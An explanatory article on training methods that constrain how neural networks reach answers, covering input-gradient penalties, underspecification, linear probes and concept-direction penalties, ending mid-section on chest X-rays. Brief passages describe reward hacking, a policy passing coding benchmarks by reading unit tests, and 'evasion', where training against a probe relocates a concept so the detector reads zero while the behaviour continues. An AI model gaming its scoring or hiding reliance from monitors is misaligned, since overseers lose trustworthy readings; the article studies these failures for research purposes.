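# Constraining a neural network's internal reasoning during training

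## Why train on how a network reaches its answer?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which engineers fit to examples. Ordinary training uses only the network's outputs, adjusting the parameters until those outputs match the right answers more often. Over the past decade, researchers have developed methods that also constrain the calculation between input and output, because a network can reach right answers in ways that make it unsafe to use, and testing its answers will often miss this.

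### How ordinary training works

Suppose a hospital wants a network that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The input is a list of numbers from the patient's record, such as age, temperature, heart rate, and a 1 or 0 for whether the patient has asthma. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, adds up the results, usually applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. A layer's activation is the list it produces for a given input. The last layer's output is the estimated probability of death.

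Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network is. If a network predicted that a patient would die with probability p, and the patient died, the usual loss is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Language models train on the same quantity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines the loss for a piece of text as the sum of −log P over its tokens (words or fragments of words), where P is the probability the model assigned to each token based on the ones before it.

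Gradient descent then lowers the loss by repeatedly moving every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it. The gradient, which lists how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter moved slightly, gives that direction. Nothing else shapes the middle layers. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that the training objective doesn't distinguish between two internal features that reduce the loss equally well.

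### The pneumonia model

The example of the hospital network is real. In the mid-1990s, a research project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* in 2015.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the comparison. On one dataset they reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted risk factors. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Here, the network gave a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived about 86% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking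 would score 1.0.

The project also tried a system that learned readable rules. It was less accurate, but one of its rules worried the team because it assigned patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. But the pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

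Nobody found this rule by inspecting the neural network. The team reasoned that if the rule system had learned the pattern, the network surely had too, and they rejected the network for clinical use. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they worried more about other patterns the network might have learned that no one had noticed. They used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma rule, but a person could find the weight on asthma and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate transparent model to 14,199 patient records. It learned the asthma rule too, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons.

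A conventional test could not have exposed the fault, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients and had received the same care. The asthma rule therefore improved the test score. It would have caused harm once hospitals used the predictions to decide whom to treat, since an asthmatic patient sent home loses the care that made asthma look safe. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that an insurer setting prices would be right to use the same rule. Whether the rule is a mistake depends on the purpose of the predictions, which is not recorded in the data or the loss.

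*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) retells the story, with a model that predicts hospital readmission instead of death, and uses it to draw a distinction that later work has kept. A model is accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but it is right for the right reasons only if its learned rules also generalise well and agree with expert knowledge of the problem.

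### Why the data leave the computation open

This looseness is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to a training procedure that could return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data resembling the training data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) quantifies underspecification as the number of ways to fit the data that yield different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

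D'Amour and colleagues showed the effect by training one image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the random parts of training, such as the starting parameters. On the standard test, all 50 models scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7%, as might be expected, but the standard deviation also rose to 2.4 points. The models had settled on different ways of recognising objects, and their standard test scores were of little or no use in predicting which would do better on the pixelated images.

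D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the pneumonia model from cases where several computations score equally well. The loss alone does not favor the sensible computation in either case, but a constraint affects accuracy differently. Asthma really did predict survival in the pneumonia records, so the most accurate model of those records has to use it, and retraining with a new seed would reproduce the fault. Forbidding the rule would lower the test score, and the hospital would have to accept that. When several computations score equally well, a constraint only has to choose among them, and the experiments suggest that choosing the sensible one need not reduce accuracy.

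Networks can even give the same output for every possible input and still differ inside. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The first layer multiplies the input x by a table of parameters W₁ to give the activation h = W₁x, and the second multiplies h by W₂ to give the output W₂W₁x. If W₁ is replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible table of numbers, the activation becomes Qh, but the output stays the same because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

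A network can solve the same task with very different internal activations. Braun and colleagues found parameters that let a network solve its task perfectly while its activations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. They also proved that robustness to noise in the parameters forces the activations to reflect the structure of the task, but neither low error on new data nor robustness to noise in the inputs does. The proofs cover only linear networks, though simulations with non-linear ones followed the same pattern.

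In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw exactly the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the first one's picture. Each unit's behaviour in such a network is itself an image, so they could compare the two unit by unit. The evolved network had fairly tidy, separate parts, while the one trained by gradient descent split single ideas across disconnected pieces and mixed unrelated ideas together. Kumar and colleagues suspect that similar disorder harms generalisation in large models, but this is still a hypothesis based on tiny networks that each draw one image.

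### Rewards leave the same gap

For many tasks, no one can write down the right output token by token, so reinforcement learning trains the model on a score instead. The model, called the policy, receives a prompt and samples one complete response, called a rollout. A program or a second model assigns the rollout a numerical score, called the reward, and the training update makes high-scoring responses more probable.

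Without a constraint, this process drifts towards whatever the scorer overrates. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a textbook, warns that maximising reward can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit errors in the reward model. The usual precaution is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In the form Lambert gives, training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence between the policy and a reference model, normally the model before reinforcement learning. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. In practice, the program estimates the divergence by averaging log P − log Q over sampled responses, where P is the policy's probability for the response and Q is the reference model's. A response whose probability has risen from 0.002 to 0.2 contributes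 log 100, or about 4.6, so its reward must be correspondingly higher to offset the penalty.

Both the reward and the KL penalty depend only on outputs. Fel and colleagues point out that a policy that passes a programming benchmark by reading the unit tests may earn the same reward as one that solves the problem. Reading the tests is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Similarly, the KL divergence between two networks with identical output probabilities is zero, no matter how differently they compute them.

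### Reading a concept, and asking whether it matters

Constraining a network's internal reasoning requires a way to read it, and the most common tool is a linear probe. A researcher runs the network on inputs with and without a concept, records the activations z at some layer, and fits a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe's score is ⟨z, v⟩ + b, a sum of the activation's entries weighted by v, plus a constant b. A related quantity is the concept direction, along which activations differ when the concept is present. A simple estimate of it is the average activation with the concept minus the average without. AUROC on new inputs measures how well the probe or the concept direction detects the concept.

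An accurate probe shows that a network's activations contain certain information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a network that scores résumés may well represent an applicant's gender, since names and pronouns carry it, and a probe could read it off with high accuracy. The employer requires that the score not depend on gender. Fel and colleagues distinguish expression, the extent to which a concept is present in a model's outputs or activations, from reliance, the extent to which an answer would change if the concept changed. The network may express gender in its activations but must not rely on it. The requirements are nearly reversed for a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests, which must rely on recognising harm in order to refuse but must not express harmful content in what it writes.

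Someone reading the résumé can see that it mentions gender, but to learn whether the score depends on gender, they have to change it and run the screener again. D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 versions of the language model BERT, trained to judge how similar two sentences are. They measured whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. They then correlated the gap with the share of women in each profession in US statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, and how much a version relied on gender was largely due to chance. Performance on the actual task varied only between 0.87 and 0.90.

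Deleting the problematic column from the data is often a poor remedy. In the pneumonia case, removing asthma leaves wheezing and chronic lung disease in the records, and these can partly stand in for it. Caruana argues that deletion does not solve the pneumonia problem and that it is better to keep variables like asthma and control how the model uses them.

### Three ways in, and what can go wrong

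Researchers can constrain the computation itself in three main ways. They can penalise dependence by adding a loss term that grows with how much the answer would change if an unwanted input or concept changed. They can score activations by running a probe on the network during training and penalising high readings through the loss or the reward. Or they can route gradients by masking the updates so that chosen data change only chosen parts of the network.

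A reading of a network's internals may stop being a good one once it becomes a training target, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. Fel and colleagues write that the model is optimised against "the very instrument used to observe it", and the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe shows how that could fail.

Suppose a layer has three units, where the first encodes asthma, the second encodes age and the third is idle. A probe on the first unit reads asthma perfectly, and the engineers add its reading to the loss. Gradient descent can lower that loss by removing asthma from the calculation, as the engineers intended. It can also lower it by moving asthma to the third unit and adjusting the next layer to match. The probe then reads zero, but every prediction stays the same, so a KL penalty registers no change. Researchers call this "evasion", meaning that the unwanted behaviour continues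 but the detector no longer flags it. Because the probe gives the same reading in both cases, the engineers would need a test that played no part in the training to find out which network they had.

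## How does penalising input gradients change what a network learns?

The most direct way to stop a network from relying on something is to measure how much its answer depends on it and add that amount to the loss. If the thing to ignore is part of the input, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, the dependence can be measured with the input gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Unlike the gradient used in ordinary training, which measures the effect of changing the parameters while the input stays fixed, the input gradient holds the parameters fixed. Computing it takes little computation, about as much as making the prediction.

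### The loss, term by term

Ross and colleagues built their 2017 method on this quantity. Suppose each training example n has several input features j and belongs to one of several classes k. Let yₙₖ be 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and let ŷₙₖ be the probability the network gives that class. The loss is

L = Σₙₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the cross-entropy, which extends the −log p loss of the pneumonia example to any number of classes. The last term, weight decay, keeps the parameters θ small by penalising the sum of their squares. Both were standard. The middle term is new and depends on a mask A that a person supplies. The mask is 1 where feature j should be irrelevant to example n and 0 elsewhere. For each feature marked 1, the program adds up the log probabilities of all the classes, finds how fast that total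 changes as the feature changes, and adds the square of that rate to the penalty.

In experiments, penalising the input gradients of log probabilities worked better than penalising those of probabilities, and summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class.

Ross and colleagues penalise gradients on irrelevant features rather than rewarding large gradients on relevant ones, because a network that uses the right features often has small gradients on them. For example, if an image plainly shows a 7, brightening one pixel of the stroke barely changes the predicted probability of a 7. The gradient on an irrelevant feature should be zero, but nobody knows in advance how large it should be on a relevant one.

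The mask has a separate row for each example, so a corner pixel can be marked irrelevant in one image and left unmarked in another where it is part of the object. Unannotated examples get a row of zeros, and the network trains on them as usual. Because the penalty is soft, the network can still use a marked feature if the data support it strongly enough, which is useful when people draw masks imprecisely.

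Penalising input gradients is a much older idea. Drucker and LeCun introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation" and applied it to every input feature to improve generalisation. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, shows that double backpropagation is nearly the special case in which the mask is all ones. The name comes from differentiating twice. One backward pass through the layers gives the input gradient, but shrinking that gradient by gradient descent requires calculating how it changes with each parameter. This is a second derivative, so the program must also differentiate through the first backward pass.

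The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose. Engineers normally try several values and keep the one that scores best on held-out data, but if those data contain the same misleading pattern, this favours a penalty too weak to remove it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger λ₁ the network did no better than random guessing.

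### Two features that always agree

A very small model shows what the penalty does. Suppose every training input is either (1, 1), labelled positive, or (−1, −1), labelled negative. The model computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the probability it gives to the positive label is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give z = 2 on the first input and z = −2 on the second, so both models give the right label a probability of 0.88 and have the same cross-entropy. They differ on the input (1, −1), which never appears in training. On that input, the first model gives the positive label a probability of 0.5 (z = 0), while the second gives it 0.88 (z = 2). If the second feature is a hospital tag, only the second model is safe to move to another hospital.

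Ordinary weight decay favours the wrong model here, the one that uses both features, because the squared weights sum to 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0).

If the second feature is marked as irrelevant, the derivative inside the penalty is (1 − 2p)w₂ for two classes. On either training input, its square is about 0.58 for the weights (1, 1) and exactly 0 for (2, 0). Unless λ₁ is tiny, the penalty outweighs the weight decay, and gradient descent lowers w₂ while the cross-entropy raises w₁ to compensate. Because of the factor (1 − 2p), the penalty also disappears if the model only guesses, with p = 0.5 on every input, so too strong a penalty ruins the model.

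### What happened in the experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested the method on images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours, where either of two rules could separate the two classes. In one class, the four corners matched and the three middle pixels of the top row all differed from one another, while in the other class neither was true. A network with two hidden layers learned the corner rule from every random starting point. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead.

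The network needed about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset, to switch rules, but only 50 if every training batch included them. Over a wide range of intermediate penalty strengths and annotation counts, it used a mixture of both rules, so a weak penalty may only reduce the network's reliance on a shortcut without eliminating it.

Decoy MNIST is a harder test that later researchers have often reused. It adds a small grey square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. With the squares marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy matched the 96% that the same network reached on ordinary MNIST.

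The third dataset, Iris-Cancer, has 100 rows, each combining four measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements of a breast tumour. Each type of tumour is always paired with the same species of iris. The network averaged 92% accuracy on test rows, but only 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements. A network trained with a penalty on its input gradients for those measurements scored almost the same with and without them.

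These tests are convincing evidence that the penalty changed what the predictions depended on, because the researchers measured accuracy after breaking the shortcut in the test data. But they had planted each shortcut themselves, so they knew exactly where to put the mask.

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, repeated the Decoy MNIST test in a comparison of six methods. Their network scored 78.9% without the penalty and 98.8% with it, the same as its score on images with no squares. On a version with pictures of clothing, the penalty raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%. The penalty could also repair a network that had already learned the shortcut. When they switched it on after 50 passes through the training data, accuracy dropped sharply and then recovered.

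### Searching for other rules without a mask

Often nobody knows which features to mark as irrelevant, so Ross and colleagues proposed a search that produces its own masks. It trains a network normally, masks the inputs with the largest gradients (in most experiments, gradients at least 67% as large as the largest one), and trains a second network. It then adds the inputs with the second network's largest gradients to the mask and trains a third, and so on. An expert can inspect the resulting models, which are accurate for different reasons, and choose one.

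On the colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had nothing left to use and did badly. On Decoy MNIST, the search recovered the normal test accuracy after one round, although by the last round some networks had gone back to the grey squares. On Iris-Cancer, later networks did worse in training but better on the test because they had stopped using the flower measurements, even though no one had marked these as misleading.

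The search fails when the first network uses every useful feature. Ross gives an example with two features, either of which would be enough to separate the classes. The network learned a diagonal boundary that used both, much like the weights (1, 1) above, so the search marked both features and left none for the next network to use. He solved this by training two networks together and penalising them for having similar input gradients, which produced one network for each feature. Even then, the search only supplies candidate networks, and a doctor would still have to reject one that relied on asthma, as in the pneumonia case.

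### A zero gradient does not mean zero dependence

The penalty constrains the slope only at the training inputs, and a network can satisfy it there while still using the feature. For example, the two-feature model could use the curve g(x₂) = (3x₂ − x₂³)/2 in place of w₂x₂, with w₁ = 1. The curve equals −1 at x₂ = −1 and 1 at x₂ = 1, so the new model gives the same answers as the weights (1, 1) on all the training data. But the curve's slope, (3 − 3x₂²)/2, is zero at both points, and so is the penalty. The new model still gives z = 0 on the input (1, −1), so it depends on the second feature as much as before, even though the gradient measurement no longer detects this.

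A network trained with a gradient penalty can ignore a feature near the training points but still depend on it elsewhere. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on points in a plane and penalised its gradient with respect to the vertical coordinate. The boundary between the classes should have been vertical, since the network was meant to ignore that coordinate. It was nearly vertical next to each training point but curved in between, and it straightened only when they added strong weight decay. They also proved that in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions, the prediction can still change with an irrelevant feature even if the slope along that feature is zero at every training point, unless the whole function is very smooth.

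Penalising input gradients can also make a network less sensitive to relevant features, because an easy way to make irrelevant gradients small is to make every gradient small. Heo and colleagues saw signs of this on ISIC, a set of skin photographs in which about half the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them. An ordinary network recognised 55.9% of harmless lesions without a patch, and the gradient penalty raised this to 67.1%. But the share of cancers recognised fell from 79.6% to 63.2%, which makes the penalised network a worse screening tool.

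Their alternative was to change the marked features during training and still require the right answer. For each example, the program searches within a fixed limit for the change to those features that harms the prediction most, then trains on the result. This tests the features over a range of values instead of measuring a slope at one point. It works less well when there are many irrelevant features, because the search can't cover them all. Heo and colleagues analysed a linear example that uses random changes in place of the worst ones. In it, D irrelevant features each copy the label, and one relevant feature tracks the label with some noise. The relevant feature gets a weight of K/(D + K), where K is larger when there is less noise. With K = 10 and D = 90, it gets a weight of 0.1 and the irrelevant features share the remaining 0.9.

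Penalising input gradients and training on worst-case changes have different weaknesses, and combining them worked much better than either alone. Heo and colleagues made a harder version of Decoy MNIST in which the decoy fills half the image and randomly swaps sides with the digit. An ordinary network scored 15.1%, the gradient penalty alone 72.5%, and training on worst-case changes alone 67.6%. The combination scored 96.9%.

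*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) combines these ideas in a single term. It penalises the largest gradient anywhere in a region around each training input, where the region covers changes to the marked features only. In the curved model above, moving x₂ from 1 to 0.5 gives a slope of 1.125, which this penalty would catch. Finding the true maximum is intractable for realistic networks, so the paper tries three approximations: sampling random points, using gradient steps to search for a point with a large gradient, and computing a guaranteed upper bound. The table gives the results for the worst-scoring group in each dataset, such as harmless lesions without a patch.

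| Dataset | No penalty | Penalty at the training input | Penalty over a region (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| Skin images with added decoys | 48.4% | 68.3% | 78.1% |
| Film reviews with added decoys | 0.1% | 64.7% | 83.0% |
| ISIC skin photographs | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% |
| Diseased and healthy plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 82.3% |

The last column shows the best of three versions, so it somewhat overstates how well the method works. On the plant images, the random-sampling version reached only 66.5%, and some scores varied a lot between runs. Still, the best version beat the original penalty on every dataset, by 9 to 18 points. The guaranteed bound was the best version on three of the five datasets, but Ghitu and colleagues report no results with it for the film reviews or for their largest image benchmark, where they used bigger networks.

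### Who draws the masks?

Heo and colleagues call making masks "laborious and non-trivial", but the work may be modest when the shortcut is simple. In the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, a few dozen masks were enough for the original penalty to overcome the grey squares. Masks that covered only part of each square raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 for complete masks. Ghitu and colleagues found that their method could work with masks on only a fifth of the training examples.

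Friedrich and colleagues also tried masks in arbitrary places to check whether it mattered what the masks covered. It did for the original penalty, which raised accuracy by only 3.3 points with arbitrary masks. A rival method that penalises a different kind of explanation gained 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so its improvement evidently depended little on what people had marked.

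Some recent work automates the marking. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes ALIGN, which trains a second network alongside the classifier to produce the masks without human annotation. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) applies a squared penalty to words flagged as spurious, so that a model trained on one kind of text can judge sentiment in another. An optional second term makes the model's internal representations of a text and an altered copy more similar, but on the hardest transfers the penalty worked best without this term.

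Automation helps less with shortcuts that nobody suspects. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised reliance on the coloured patches in ISIC, the network's explanations highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a previously unnoticed possible shortcut. This discovery was useful, but the network may simply have moved from one wrong reason to another. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues more generally that penalising wrong reasons does not necessarily produce right ones, and that it is much easier to point out the right reason than to list every possible mistake.

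Friedrich and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of which is easier. The relevant part of an image is usually much smaller than the irrelevant part, and people often recognise a wrong reason without being able to state the right one. The one method in their comparison that rewarded right reasons worked on Decoy MNIST, but it scored 58.2% on the clothing images, no better than no treatment. Rewarding attention to the object doesn't stop a network from using the decoy as well. Both objections seem right to me in different cases, and the choice probably depends on whether the relevant evidence or the shortcut is easier to mark.

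### When the explanation improves and the model does not

An input gradient can be displayed as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image where small changes would most affect the prediction. Doctors and engineers use these maps to check whether a model relies on the right parts of the image. A gradient penalty directly trains the model to produce a good map, so a good map afterwards is weak evidence that the model has improved.

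In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the connection on chest X-rays. They combined images from two sources so that 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts in the training set came from one source, and reversed the pattern in the test set. An ordinary network reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 when source and disease were unrelated. Adding the penalty of Ross and colleagues, with the edges of the image marked as irrelevant, lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.57. In a second test, the task was to detect pneumonia and the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The ordinary network scored 0.20, well below chance because the shortcut predicted the wrong answer in the test set, and the penalised one scored 0.21.

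Other methods did improve the predictions, but not always the saliency maps. One trained the network to produce similar activations whether or not the irrelevant pixels were scrambled. On the pneumonia task, it raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap between the saliency map and the region doctors had marked fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08. Viviano and colleagues suggest that some shortcuts lie inside the marked region. The direction of an X-ray also changes how the lungs look, which a mask around the lungs cannot remove. Their datasets were small and the shifts severe. They also tried penalty strengths only up to 10, whereas Ross and colleagues had mostly used 1,000, so the penalty may have been too weak for a fair test.

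The penalty can also improve one kind of explanation more than another. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of each explanation fell on the decoy. On Decoy MNIST, the penalty cut this share from 23.1% to 0.0% for input gradients, the explanation it trains on, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME, which hides parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes. On the ISIC photographs, the share for input gradients halved from 33.2% to 16.6%, but accuracy on test images without the decoy stayed at about 88%. Friedrich and colleagues therefore could not conclude from accuracy that the penalty had corrected the network.

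Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel separate these effects more cleanly in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026). They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that matched the clothing, or a colour tint over the whole image. They then broke the link between shortcut and label at test time. They also showed the networks the clothing alone and the shortcut alone to see which one the predictions followed.

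Averaged over the settings, penalties on the saliency map increased the share of it that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but average accuracy without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. The researchers also tried a simpler use of the same masks, adding training images with everything but the clothing blanked out. This raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points, although the maps improved less. Dembinsky and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law in which the target is agreement with the mask.

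Dembinsky and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the large gains on Decoy MNIST, but the experiments differed in several ways. Dembinsky and colleagues penalised the share of the map that fell outside the clothing, not the raw size of the gradient, and their penalty was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss. They report that the maps shifted at low penalty strengths and then stopped changing, which suggests that a modestly stronger penalty would not have helped much. They also did not test the penalty over a region, which Ghitu and colleagues had proposed the year before and which is the version best suited to reducing the mismatch between the map and the network's behaviour.

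The colour tint was difficult for every method, including training on the clothing alone, because it covered the clothing as well as the background. A mask can only mark part of the input, and many things a network should ignore don't occupy a separate part. The applicant's gender in the résumé example is one of them, so to make a network ignore it, engineers have to find where the network represents it internally.

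## How can a network be made to ignore a concept it represents internally?

Engineers can apply a gradient penalty to a network's internal activations instead of its input, because concepts such as an applicant's gender or a colour tint change those activations. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) tested this on image classifiers with planted shortcuts. Some shortcuts covered the whole image, such as extra brightness in hand X-rays of one class. On these, the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues tended to fail, and the network's attention moved to arbitrary features. A penalty at an inner layer reduced attention to the shortcut more reliably and needed only a yes-or-no label for each image.

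Fel and colleagues later extended the approach to larger vision models and to language models. Their company, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such methods work.

### Penalising reliance on a direction

The method splits the network at a chosen layer. The layers up to that point, called the encoder, turn the input into an activation z. The remaining layers, called the readout, turn z into a single number s(z), such as the score for one class. If v is a concept direction of length 1, then ⟨z, v⟩ is the amount of the concept in the activation. The training loss is

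L = task loss + λ · average of ν²

where ν measures how much the readout relies on the concept in one example. Fel and colleagues tested several measures, including these:

- Gradient: ν = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩, the rate at which the readout changes as the activation moves along v.
- Gradient times input: ν = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩ · ⟨z, v⟩, the same rate multiplied by the amount of the concept present.
- Shuffle: ν = s(z′) − s(z), where z′ is the same activation with another example's amount of the concept.

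For a résumé screener, the shuffle version replaces each applicant's gender reading with another applicant's and measures how much the score changes. The gradient-times-input measure also falls if the encoder stops representing gender, which the employer does not require.

If the readout is linear, s(z) = ⟨w, z⟩ + b, each measure is zero exactly when ⟨w, v⟩ = 0. Fel and colleagues prove that all the penalties then lead to the same solutions, as long as at least one of the best solutions to the task doesn't use the concept.

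With a non-linear readout, the measures can disagree. In the model with output x₁ + (3x₂ − x₂³)/2, the input gradient missed the dependence on x₂ because the curve is flat at the training values, 1 and −1. If x₂ is the amount of the concept, both gradient versions are also zero there. The shuffle version detects the dependence because it sometimes swaps a 1 for a −1, which changes the output from 2 to 0. But the swap is a fair test only if it changes nothing else that the activation represents.

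### Why the best detector gives the wrong direction

The penalty works only if v is the direction along which activations move when the concept changes. The direction of a trained probe can be a badly wrong choice for v, even though it is an obvious one.

Suppose a résumé screener's activation has two entries. The first is gender plus experience, with gender coded as 1 or −1, and the second is experience alone. Gender and experience are unrelated. A probe can recover gender perfectly by subtracting the second entry from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But changing gender alone changes only the first entry, so the difference of means between the two genders points along (1, 0).

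Let the readout be w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. A penalty along the probe's direction pushes w₁ − w₂ to zero. The readout z₁ + z₂ incurs no penalty but still depends on gender, since it equals gender plus twice experience. A penalty along the difference of means pushes w₁ to zero, so the readout can depend only on experience.

The probe finds the wrong direction because detecting gender accurately requires canceling out everything else that affects the same activation entries. In general, the best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance of the activations, a table of how their entries vary together. This direction matches v if the activations vary equally in every direction, which is rare in real networks.

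Dreyer and colleagues measured the mismatch by adding a planted shortcut to an image, recording how the activation changed, and comparing that change with each estimated direction. In one network, directions from several kinds of probe had an average alignment below 60%, where 100% means the same direction. A direction based on the correlation between activations and labels, which is proportional to the difference of means for a yes-or-no label, scored above 90%. Heatmaps for all the directions highlighted the planted shortcuts about equally well, so they did not reveal which directions were bad. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that rescaling one feature can also turn a logistic-regression probe away from the concept, and that people who train such probes often skip the normalisation that would prevent this.

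### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is a standard test in which a network must tell land birds from water birds in images made by pasting the birds onto photographs of land or water. Fel and colleagues built a version in which all 2,066 training birds had the matching background, so a network could classify every training image correctly from the background alone. Common remedies for shortcuts give extra weight to the exceptions, but this training set had none.

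They trained DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, and tested it on 256 birds, each shown on both land and water. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. To find the background direction, they placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the difference in activations. This did not require knowing the type of bird.

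Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Applying a penalty at the last layer while training the whole network raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the version of the penalty. With the penalty at a middle layer, accuracy ranged from 85.9% for the gradient-times-input version to 93.8% for the shuffle version.

When the encoder was frozen, the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. In a comparison using gradient times input, the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, against about 80% for the direction of a logistic-regression probe. Fel and colleagues also tried a family of directions that maximise R² · Vᵞ, where R² is how well the direction predicts the background, V is how much the activations vary along it, and γ is the weight given to variation. At γ = 0, where only prediction counts, worst-group accuracy was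 61% to 63%. Accuracy rose as γ increased, levelled off between γ = 1 (the difference of means) and γ = 2, and then fell. Activations tend to vary little along a direction chosen only for prediction, so the readout can still use the background through other directions when that one is penalised.

A direction can also go out of date if the encoder is still training, because the encoder may start to represent the background along a new direction that the penalty does not cover. Dreyer and colleagues avoided this by freezing every layer up to the one they penalised. Fel and colleagues instead recomputed the direction from the same paired images, every 100 steps in the main runs. In a separate test with updates every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. When updates were much further apart, the network went back to using the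 background between them.

The 64 paired birds supplied examples that the training data lacked, birds on the wrong background. Making these pairs required someone to suspect that the network was relying on the background, and to be able to change it while keeping the bird the same. Once the background direction is known, deleting it from the activations is an alternative to the penalty. With a frozen encoder, this gave similar accuracy, but the original detector could no longer detect the background.

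### Rules that apply only in some images

A penalty can also depend on whether an internal concept is active. Fel and colleagues took concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They applied each penalty only to images in which a chosen feature was active.

Researchers trained one network to recognise golf balls by relying on the tee if there was one and on the ball otherwise. When a tee was present, covering it lowered the golf-ball score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. In images without a tee, the network behaved much like one trained to rely on the ball. This rule isn't useful in itself, but it shows more control than a fixed ban on a feature. A hospital might similarly want a model to ignore a cue in some patients and use it in others.

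### A chest drain that gives away the diagnosis

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease, and it would then miss patients who have not been treated yet. This resembles the asthma problem, where hospital care also changed the pattern in the records.

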